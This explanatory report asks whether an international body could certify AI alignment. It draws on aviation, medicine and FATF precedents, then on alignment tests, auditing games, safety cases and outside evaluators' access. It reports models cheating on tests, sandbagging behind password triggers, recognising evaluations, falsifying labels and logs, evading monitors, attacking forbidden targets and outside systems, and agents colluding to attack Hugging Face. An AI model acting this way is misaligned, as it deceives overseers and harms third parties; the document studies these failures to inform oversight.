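If accidents happen independently of one another, a country that averages about one every eight years has about a 28% chance of getting through a decade without any. A country of the same size where flying is twice as dangerous still has about an 8% chance. A clean record or a single crash is therefore weak evidence of how good a country's oversight is.

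Audits of individual airlines give slightly more direct evidence. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, runs a safety audit that airlines must pass to join its register. According to IATA, airlines on the register had 0.92 accidents per million flights in 2024, compared with 1.70 for the others. The audit may well have made some of these airlines safer, but careful airlines are more likely to apply and to pass, so it's hard to know how much of the gap the audit caused.

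### Tests of medicines

Medicines offer the best data, because a laboratory can test a tablet without knowing who approved it. In 2008, researchers working with WHO collected 935 samples of malaria medicines in Cameroon, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Tanzania. They screened them with simple field tests and sent 267 to laboratories for full analysis. WHO's *Survey of the Quality of Selected Antimalarial Medicines Circulating in Six Countries of Sub-Saharan Africa* (2011) reports that 28.5% of these failed, compared with fewer than 4% of the WHO-prequalified medicines.

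The difference is large, but prequalification may not explain all of it. Prequalified malaria medicines often reach patients through donor programmes that store and transport them well, while a private shop may leave its stock in the heat. Competent manufacturers are also more likely to apply for prequalification. The failure rate varied greatly by country, with nearly two-thirds of the Nigerian samples failing. The comparison therefore depends partly on where the researchers found each kind of medicine.

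A larger study, *Anti-infective medicine quality* (2012) by Roger Bate and colleagues, found a smaller gap. They tested more than 2,600 samples of medicines for malaria, tuberculosis and bacterial infections, bought in developing and middle-income countries. About 1% of the medicines approved by a stringent national regulator failed, compared with about 7% of those with WHO prequalification and 13% of those with neither. The tests were more basic than WHO's full laboratory analysis and would have missed some faults.

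In both studies, prequalified medicines were better than unapproved ones, but the size of the difference varied. For a ministry without a laboratory, this is good evidence that WHO's list is worth consulting. It doesn't show what would have happened at the same factories if WHO had never inspected them.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

Finance offers better evidence of how governments respond to an unfavourable international finding. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a group of about 40 members, mostly governments, that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Experts from other countries assess each state's laws and how well it applies them. The FATF then publishes a "grey list" of states that have serious gaps but have promised to fix them, and a "black list" of the worst cases. Trager and colleagues treat the FATF as another model for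 certifying how states regulate AI.

The FATF cannot fine a country or close its banks, and most of the pressure on listed countries comes from banks and investors. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing in line with the FATF's standard sooner than unlisted countries did. Her evidence suggests that they acted sooner because banks moved business away from them, which made delay more expensive.

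Kida and Paetzold's IMF working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021) found that capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of GDP on average after a country was grey-listed. The study covered 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to choose which economic and political variables to control for.

That estimate is surprisingly large and deserves some caution. A government that the FATF lists for neglecting its banking rules may also be deterring investors in other ways, and statistical controls remove only the differences that researchers can measure. An earlier study, *Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017), found no general fall in cross-border bank lending after a listing. The evidence that listing speeds up legislation is therefore stronger than the evidence about its financial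 cost.

Neither Morse nor Kida and Paetzold measured whether criminals laundered less money. A country can pass the required law quickly and then neglect to enforce it. Some governments have used such laws against charities and political opponents, as the FATF acknowledges. An international body that listed countries for poor AI regulation could probably get them to pass AI laws, but the FATF's record is no evidence that AI models would become safer.

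### Why there is no such study of nuclear reviews

No comparable study of the IAEA's peer reviews seems to exist. Since the regulatory missions began in 2006, the world's roughly 440 reactors have operated for about 9,000 reactor-years, and only one nuclear power station has had a major accident. One accident is too few for any statistical comparison of reviewed and unreviewed countries, and it happened in Japan, which had been reviewed.

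Researchers could count minor incidents instead, but power stations and regulators report those themselves, so an honest country might look worse than a secretive one. Researchers could also count the recommendations each mission makes. In its report on Japan, the IAEA warns that this number is "in no way a measure" of a regulator's quality. A good regulator may receive more criticism than a bad one if its review team is more demanding.

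### Where the cases and the figures disagree

The United States scored roughly 90% when ICAO audited it, well above the world average, yet its regulator approved MCAS. Good oversight can reduce accidents across thousands of flights and still fail on one new system. People who want a certificate for frontier AI are mostly worried about a single disastrous failure, and averages are of little use in judging that risk.

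For medicines, the surveys are more favourable to WHO than the cases are, partly because they concern different problems. Laboratories in the surveys checked whether tablets had the right contents and dissolved properly, whereas the 2004 delistings concerned false or missing evidence about how the body absorbs the drugs. A tablet could pass the laboratory checks even if the company had invented its absorption data.

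The cases and statistics are more consistent on penalties, and suggest that they prompt countries to comply. Countries on the FATF's lists changed their laws sooner, and Thailand rebuilt its aviation regulator when its airlines began to lose routes. Japan faced no penalty for ignoring the 2007 suggestion on severe accidents. Sputnik V is a partial exception, since its manufacturer lost some sales when WHO refused to list it, but dozens of governments were still willing to buy it.

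An AI certifier would find it much harder to learn from its own record. Only a few companies train frontier models, and each new model differs from the last, so decades might pass before anyone had enough outcomes to compare. The medicine surveys also depended on a laboratory test that could show that WHO was wrong. To find out whether certified models were better aligned than others, researchers would need a measure of alignment independent of the certifier's tests.

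## Experiments on judging a model's alignment from outside

Testers cannot yet measure a model's alignment directly. They infer it from what the model does on tasks they set and from its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts. Researchers have also tested how well testers can detect problems by planting a fault in a model and asking colleagues to find it.

### Capability and tendency

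An AI model's capability is what it can do, and its tendency is what it does when it has a choice. Evidence that a model can do something doesn't show whether it will.

One success is enough to prove that a model has a capability. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI stressed that such results show only a model's minimum capabilities, so even a capability test can't show what a model is unable to do.

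A finding that a model is aligned is a claim about how it tends to behave, and mostly about what it will not do. A single deliberately deleted backup can disprove that claim, but a thousand well-behaved runs cannot prove it, because the model might act differently in a new situation. Its tendencies also vary with the wording of its instructions, the tools it has and how often it has already failed at the task.

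A bad tendency can spoil a capability test as well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such runs:

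| Scoring of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. With the cheating left out, the 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and on the general trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. UK AISI reports that every model it has tested for cheating attempted it, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. An international standard would need a rule on cheating before anyone ran a test, and a developer close to a legal limit would care a great deal about that rule.

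### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction p of tasks, independently each time. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small values of p:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

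If a model completes 300 trials without misbehaving, evaluators can say with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 1% of tasks. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million trials without misbehavior. A median run on UK AISI's simulated network took about 15 hours and cost $168, so 3 million runs of that kind would cost about $500 million. Even a rate of one in a million might be too high, because a popular AI agent could carry out a million tasks in a day.

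Aviation regulators ask for much more. Under American and European guidance, a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Manufacturers show this by analysis, starting from parts whose failure rates they know, rather than by flying 3 billion hours before they get a type certificate. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

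This kind of analysis is only as good as its assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognize and counter an unwanted activation of MCAS, the software involved in the two 737 MAX crashes. Researchers can hardly begin such an analysis of a frontier model, because they cannot divide it into parts with known failure rates. Using a second copy of the model as a check helps less than adding a backup pump to a machine, because both copies have the same weights and may well make the same mistake.

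The 3/n formula assumes that the trials resemble the situations in which people will use the model. Testers often choose unusually hard cases, which can make a model look worse than it is in ordinary use, but they also fail to anticipate some cases. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes unwanted actions by a model built for long tasks. Staff discovered these actions while using the model internally, after the existing pre-release tests had failed to reveal them, and OpenAI paused access.

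### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them. More laboratory tests of the same kind would have made regulators more confident in the wrong figure. An AI model might learn to do something similar in training without anyone intending it. When a model recognizes that it is being tested, researchers call this evaluation awareness.

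The effect on the formula is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a model recognizes a fraction a of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining trials can reveal anything, so the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 ÷ [n × (1 − a)]

The certifier needs twice as many trials if the model recognizes half of them as tests, and no number is enough if it recognizes them all.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The rate of "covert actions", such as secretly withholding relevant information from a user, fell from 13% to 0.4% for one of the models, o3. But the models' chains of thought often showed awareness of being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions,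 so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

Newer models seem to recognize tests often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of Apollo's tests of the model before its release in September 2026. In a simulated research job that required labeling data, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm false labels would do, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. By the formula, that would put the rate below 0.015% for this task and these instructions.

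Apollo nevertheless declined to treat the low rates as substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. In 41.1% of samples at the lower reasoning setting, and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated. GPT-5.5 had mentioned it in 27.7% of samples at the lower setting. These counts also miss cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't write that down. UK AISI found that, when asked, models can still reliably tell its alignment tests from ordinary use.

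More realistic tests may help. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had already given to AI models and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last turn of each conversation, with another model simulating the tools they used. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. A judge model, shown pairs of original and Astra conversations and asked which was real, picked the Astra version 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Still, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations.

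This is among the better alignment measurements available because the tasks were real work. At Astra's rate of 0.063%, a million such tasks a day would still produce about 630 severe flags a day. The simulation covers only work that OpenAI's staff had thought to give a model, and OpenAI cautions that it is not a direct measure of safety outside the company.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers know the right answer because they made the fault themselves. Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, ran a well-known one in March 2025. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of getting high scores from the automated scoring systems that developers use in training, even where those systems rewarded silly choices, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it did not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective.

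Three of the teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only question the model, and it failed. This is encouraging for a certifier with deep access, but the game was easier than real certification. The training data included documents describing the odd preferences, so a team could find the answer by searching them. A developer whose model picked up a bad aim by accident would have no such documents. The game also included no well-aligned models, so the teams couldn't make a false accusation.

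*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether investigators could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability. A red team trained five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The red team gave the other three odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A blue team of investigators had 160 person-hours to work out which models were which. They could question the models and examine their internal activity but not retrain them.

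The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. After it got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, it classified two correctly, the same score it would have got by labeling all five as sandbaggers.

Retraining on a single correct worked example from a test did restore every sandbagging model to its full ability. Some models that were not sandbagging improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. A certifier could use it to measure a model's capabilities, though Taylor and colleagues caution that models with a password may be easier to unlock than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own. The method helps less with alignment. The testers could supply a correct answer because they knew what a good score looked like,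 but someone looking for a hidden aim does not know what to train for.

The game involved one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, and all the sandbaggers came from one older open model, Llama 3.3. This sample is too small to estimate how often auditors would succeed. The red team also deliberately trained its models to deceive, and such deception may be harder to detect than a fault that arises by accident. But a dishonest developer could do the same, and an international certifier would have to consider that possibility. OpenAI found that a newer model, Astra, could underperform on instruction without the sandbagging monitors detecting it.

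### Two tests of one model

OpenAI and UK AISI both tested whether Astra would attack computers outside its assignment, and they got opposite rankings. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and left a second, easier target in the surrounding system that a well-behaved model should not attack. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked this forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

UK AISI simulated a similar challenge in which the internet appeared to be reachable by accident. Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Both tests were run without the filters that normally block such activity. A certifier would have judged Astra the safer model from OpenAI's test alone, but the less safe one from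 UK AISI's alone.

Small changes in wording also mattered. Earlier in September, OpenAI reported a UK AISI result of 60 out of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and 2 out of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra also often asked for permission to act, which the older models never did. It received only an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes it went ahead anyway. Reasonable people could disagree about whether the standard should give a model credit for asking.

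Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes it spotted real flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the test exaggerates the danger. But models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of the real world as simulated before acting. UK AISI later disclosed that during one of its own evaluations, which had live internet access, models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look worse as well as better, so testers cannot correct for it in only one direction.

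Critics offered another explanation for Astra's perfect scores on some of OpenAI's tests. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, called the sudden drop in misbehaviour to about zero a sign of "whack-a-mole", according to the news site Transformer. He meant that OpenAI had suppressed particular misbehaviours without changing the drives behind them. *nostalgebraist's shortform* makes a more general version of the argument. If a developer tests many versions of a model during training and keeps adjusting until most tests pass, the released version will pass more or less by construction, whether it is honest or has learned only what the tests reward.

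OpenAI has a partial answer. It wrote two of its tests after Astra had finished training, so they could not have steered the training. In one, Astra never tried to get round a second AI model's refusal of a request, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of runs. In the other, which involved warnings and access restrictions, Astra failed 19% of the time and Sol 64%. These results are reasonable evidence of a general improvement, though a 19% failure rate is too high to justify a certificate. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, also objects that minor misbehaviour in the replayed coding tasks was almost exactly as common in Astra as in Sol. That objection looks weak, because the system card gives rates of 13.62% for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, a drop of about 30%.

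A bad result on an alignment test is easier to use than a clean one, because nobody has to settle how much a clean result proves. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after finding in its own tests that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and more often went beyond what they had authorized. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's head of safety systems on both points.

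### Safety cases

Engineers in other dangerous industries write safety cases as well as running pass-or-fail tests. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The operator of a chemical plant, for example, would list the ways a tank could burst, explain what prevents each one and attach the evidence. The regulator would then look for gaps in the argument.

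To argue that a potentially deceptive model is safe, a developer can claim that the model is not capable of scheming, that its scheming could not do serious harm, that monitoring and containment would stop it, or that the model is aligned and would not scheme. The first two arguments get weaker as models become more capable, so a developer that keeps scaling depends more and more on the last two.

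Nobody yet has a complete version of the argument from alignment. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines what one might look like. Two AI systems would debate a question, a human would judge the debate, and training would reward the systems based on that judgment. If honesty were the best way to win, training might make the systems honest. The details are hypothetical and often depend on research that nobody has done.

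In September 2026 OpenAI published its thinking on safety cases for training frontier models. In the passages that thezvi quotes, the company calls them an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because new abilities emerge with each new level of capability. Before a training run, staff would document several things:

- how they reviewed the training data and the scoring of the model's work
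- what the alignment tests showed, including signs that the model recognized or gamed them
- how they would contain and monitor the model
- which colleagues disagreed and why
- how they would pause the run or return to an earlier version

The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve it.

This document would suit a certifier because it would exist before the more powerful model, and an outsider could question it line by line. thezvi thinks full implementation would be far better than current practice but still not a sufficient case for a highly advanced model. He worries about the reliance on lists, because a list of known risks leaves out unknown ones. He also wants OpenAI to treat a model's attempt at something forbidden as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right, because even a blocked attempt is evidence of the model's tendencies.

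By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was training its frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that during research the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it depends heavily on isolating the models. A certifier that approved a training run on this basis would mainly be certifying their isolation.

Scrutinizing a safety case independently takes a lot of work. In his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Anthropic's Sam Bowman recalled that his team ended up defending a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. If an argument depends on 30 independent claims all being true, and each is 98% likely to be true, the chance that the whole set holds is about 55%.

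A better argument has layers, so that one false claim doesn't invalidate it. Suppose monitoring misses one dangerous action in 20, and containment fails to stop one in 20. If the failures are independent, one dangerous action in 400 gets through. But a model clever enough to deceive the monitor may also be good at escaping containment, in which case the figure could be much closer to one in 20. OpenAI's own measurements give some reason for concern, since Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did, and Astra could sometimes evade monitors when told to.

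Outside testers have begun to check individual claims of this kind. Under a pilot agreement announced in November 2026, Apollo will examine four claims about OpenAI's models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not encourage the models to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. Dividing alignment into smaller claims doesn't make all of them easy to verify. An auditor can investigate the claim about internal use from company records, but evaluation awareness again complicates the claim about strong tests.

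Specialists in conventional safety engineering are critical of how AI researchers have borrowed safety cases from their field. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York find "significant limitations" in the alignment community's safety cases. A well-organized argument can make weak evidence look stronger than it is, and an international certifier would probably need people trained in safety engineering as well as AI researchers to notice this.

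### The case for a limited certificate, and for none

A certifier could truthfully issue a limited certificate today. It might state that a particular set of model weights, with specified tools and instructions, passed a list of new and secret tests on a given date, and report the number of trials and the highest failure rate consistent with the results. It could add that outsiders had tried to break the containment and failed. The certificate would lapse if the developer retrained the model. A WHO listing is useful to health ministries even though it does not guarantee that every tablet is good, and a ministry that cannot test AI models might similarly prefer a narrow finding to a company's advertisement. The certifier could also refuse a certificate when a model failed, which GPT-6.1 Astra shows is a real possibility.

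Such a certificate would also give developers a reason to report bad results and fix the causes. In its review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR took some comfort from the model's visible faults, because finding them suggested that OpenAI would notice worse ones.

METR's reasoning also supports the case against any certificate. It warned that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A developer that needed a clean result to sell its model or continue training would be under pressure to remove the visible faults by whatever method worked fastest. The certifier might then be most likely to approve a model when the tests had stopped working. UK AISI similarly considers good results on its tests of whether models sabotage safety research "not sufficient to conclude that models will never undermine safety work".

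The case against certification is strongest where a certificate would let a developer train more powerful models. In UK AISI's simulated hacking challenge, GPT-5.5 completed no attacks, but its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra did. A certifier that had allowed OpenAI to train more powerful models because of GPT-5.5's result would have been wrong about both successors.

The two cases are compatible if the certificate covers only what the tests measured. But people who want a certificate before a developer scales further usually want to know how the next model will behave in untested situations. The experiments so far give a certifier fairly good grounds to refuse some models and to report narrow results about others, but not to declare that a model is aligned or that its successor will be.

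## The access and staff that outside AI testers have had

Even a narrow finding about a model depends on how much access the developer gives the testers. In Marks and colleagues' auditing game, only the teams with the model's weights and training data found its hidden objective. Developers have since given outsiders much more access, but nearly all of it is voluntary, and no international body has such access.

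### Kinds of access

| Access | What a tester can learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the model behaves for a customer | Anyone with an account |
| Safeguards removed | What the model can do when no filter blocks it | UK AISI, testing Astra in 2026 |
| Reasoning traces | What the model considered before acting | METR, at four companies in early 2026 |
| Weights and internals | What happens inside the model when it misbehaves | Goodfire, under an agreement with OpenAI |
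| Training data and logs | Which behaviour the training rewarded | Apollo, under an agreement with OpenAI |
| Staff interviews | What employees know but did not write down | METR, after the Hugging Face attack |
| Presence on site | How the company works from day to day | METR, at Anthropic since October 2026 |

A certifier would also need enough time, the freedom to choose its own questions and the right to publish. Outside testers may lack all three even when the company gives them a desk and a laptop.

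### The government institutes

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have more access than a customer could get, though a developer can still decline to submit a model. According to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which summarizes a post by OpenAI, OpenAI shared non-public tools and design details and adapted its test configurations in response to UK AISI's results. OpenAI said that CAISI had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT agent and that the company fixed them within one business day.

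Outsiders have also tested models before they were finished. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey of AI companies' safety practices, OpenAI said it had given its outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. Early access gives the developer time to fix the problems testers find, but a certifier would have to repeat its tests on the final version.

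### What METR has had

METR has probably had the widest access of any outside tester, and its terms have improved quickly. When it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it.

By early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were letting METR test models they used only internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than in earlier evaluations. METR could read the models' chains of thought. It wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide what non-public evidence METR might disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report.

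Other engagements have been narrower. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, the company gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. One METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Later in 2026, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR reports that the testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises.

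Three weeks is much shorter than the 175 days that WHO typically spends on a medicine. The testers found weaknesses quickly, which suggests that short visits are worthwhile but that a longer one would have found more.

### Joint tests by several countries

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the closest thing to an international testing body. Governments founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It later changed its name and refocused on the science of evaluation, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and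 evaluation*.

The Network has run three joint exercises:

- In November 2024 members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, several languages and its tendency to invent facts. They ran the tests on two software platforms, one from Singapore and one from Britain, and compared how differences in method affected the results.
- In February 2025 they examined whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. They gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) also wanted to know how well AI systems grade answers compared with human evaluators. Both the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI graders varied by language.
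- In July 2025 they tested agents, which plan and carry out tasks with software tools. The tasks covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

A certifier would want to know how often two national laboratories would reach different verdicts on the same model, but the exercises weren't designed to measure that. The Network presented its lessons from the pilot as findings about method, not test results. Method can matter a great deal, as OpenAI and UK AISI showed when they ranked the same two models in opposite orders. If one laboratory stops an agent after 30 steps and another lets it take 100, the second may well report that the same model is more dangerous.

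The exercises also relied largely on models that anyone can download, so they did not show whether a developer would give ten governments access to an unreleased model at the same time. The same nine participants appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), which describes the second exercise, and in UK AISI's account of the third. The United States, where most frontier developers are based, is not among them.

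In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued a best-practice document on how to run an evaluation, track its results and debug it. This should help countries run the same test in the same way, but somebody would still have to decide what score is good enough. That November, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which recognizes the Network's role in making results comparable and commits signatories to publishing their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Its commitment on access is weaker, since developers need only support independent evaluation "as appropriate".

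### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord, pledging to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators who have no uniform rules and much less power than the companies they assess.

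Publication was soon in dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict control on 5 October because they feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One proposal was for company employees to watch the embedded teams work. Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

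Ten days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

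UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The comparison fits the access but not the legal position, because Anthropic can end its agreement with METR, while a bank cannot remove its examiners.

METR was also the only evaluator on these terms at first. Evaluators on the middle tier get less information but can publish freely. Those on the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

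Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm with which it already ran a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator and agreed to pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against embedding firms that have other significant business with the developer. They were right to worry, because a firm that hopes to sell a company's products has a reason to judge it leniently, even if every member of its team is honest.

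### Evaluators inside OpenAI

OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

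OpenAI's assessors can see more than most outsiders have. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems among the resources available to them. But OpenAI must agree to the scope in advance. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorized, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

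The rule on interviews is the most restrictive of the terms that thezvi quotes. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning about a model, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive company information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, engineers who saw colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator such as Apollo.

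thezvi welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That second omission matters a great deal for certification. The safety cases that OpenAI now writes before a training run depend on staff doing what the documents describe, and a certifier would have to check that they did.

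### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what outsiders can learn after an incident, in this case the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents OpenAI was testing. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a piece of data. Some of the exercises were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but agents looking for a way to cheat found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. METR reports that about 1,200 agents used this message board and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

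Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days in July and August. They and the company agreed on seven questions, such as which models were involved and whether those models had tried to hide their actions. The scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how training had produced the behaviour. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

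The first visit lasted two days, and the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts and a far better understanding of what had happened. For example, they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project until the third visit, when they learned that it was an agent's name. A certifier allowed only one short visit might have published that mistake.

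The investigators also checked how much was missing from the transcripts by taking a random sample of 100 messages and looking for the agents that had sent them. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. This is a good method for any certifier that depends on a company's records, because it can expose gaps without access to the whole archive.

Other limits were harder to overcome. The investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions, although all the cases METR saw were small experiments.

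OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR states that it disclosed in the report any other removal that was important to its conclusions. It also admits that, while drafting, it considered whether a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators again, but it stands by its findings. An official accident investigator has less need to worry about this, because they can legally investigate without an invitation.

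### Testers that lose control of the test

Outside testers can cause incidents. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had acted beyond the intended boundaries in cyber tests run by two external partners (OpenAI, 2026). UK AISI and Anthropic have had similar incidents in their own tests.

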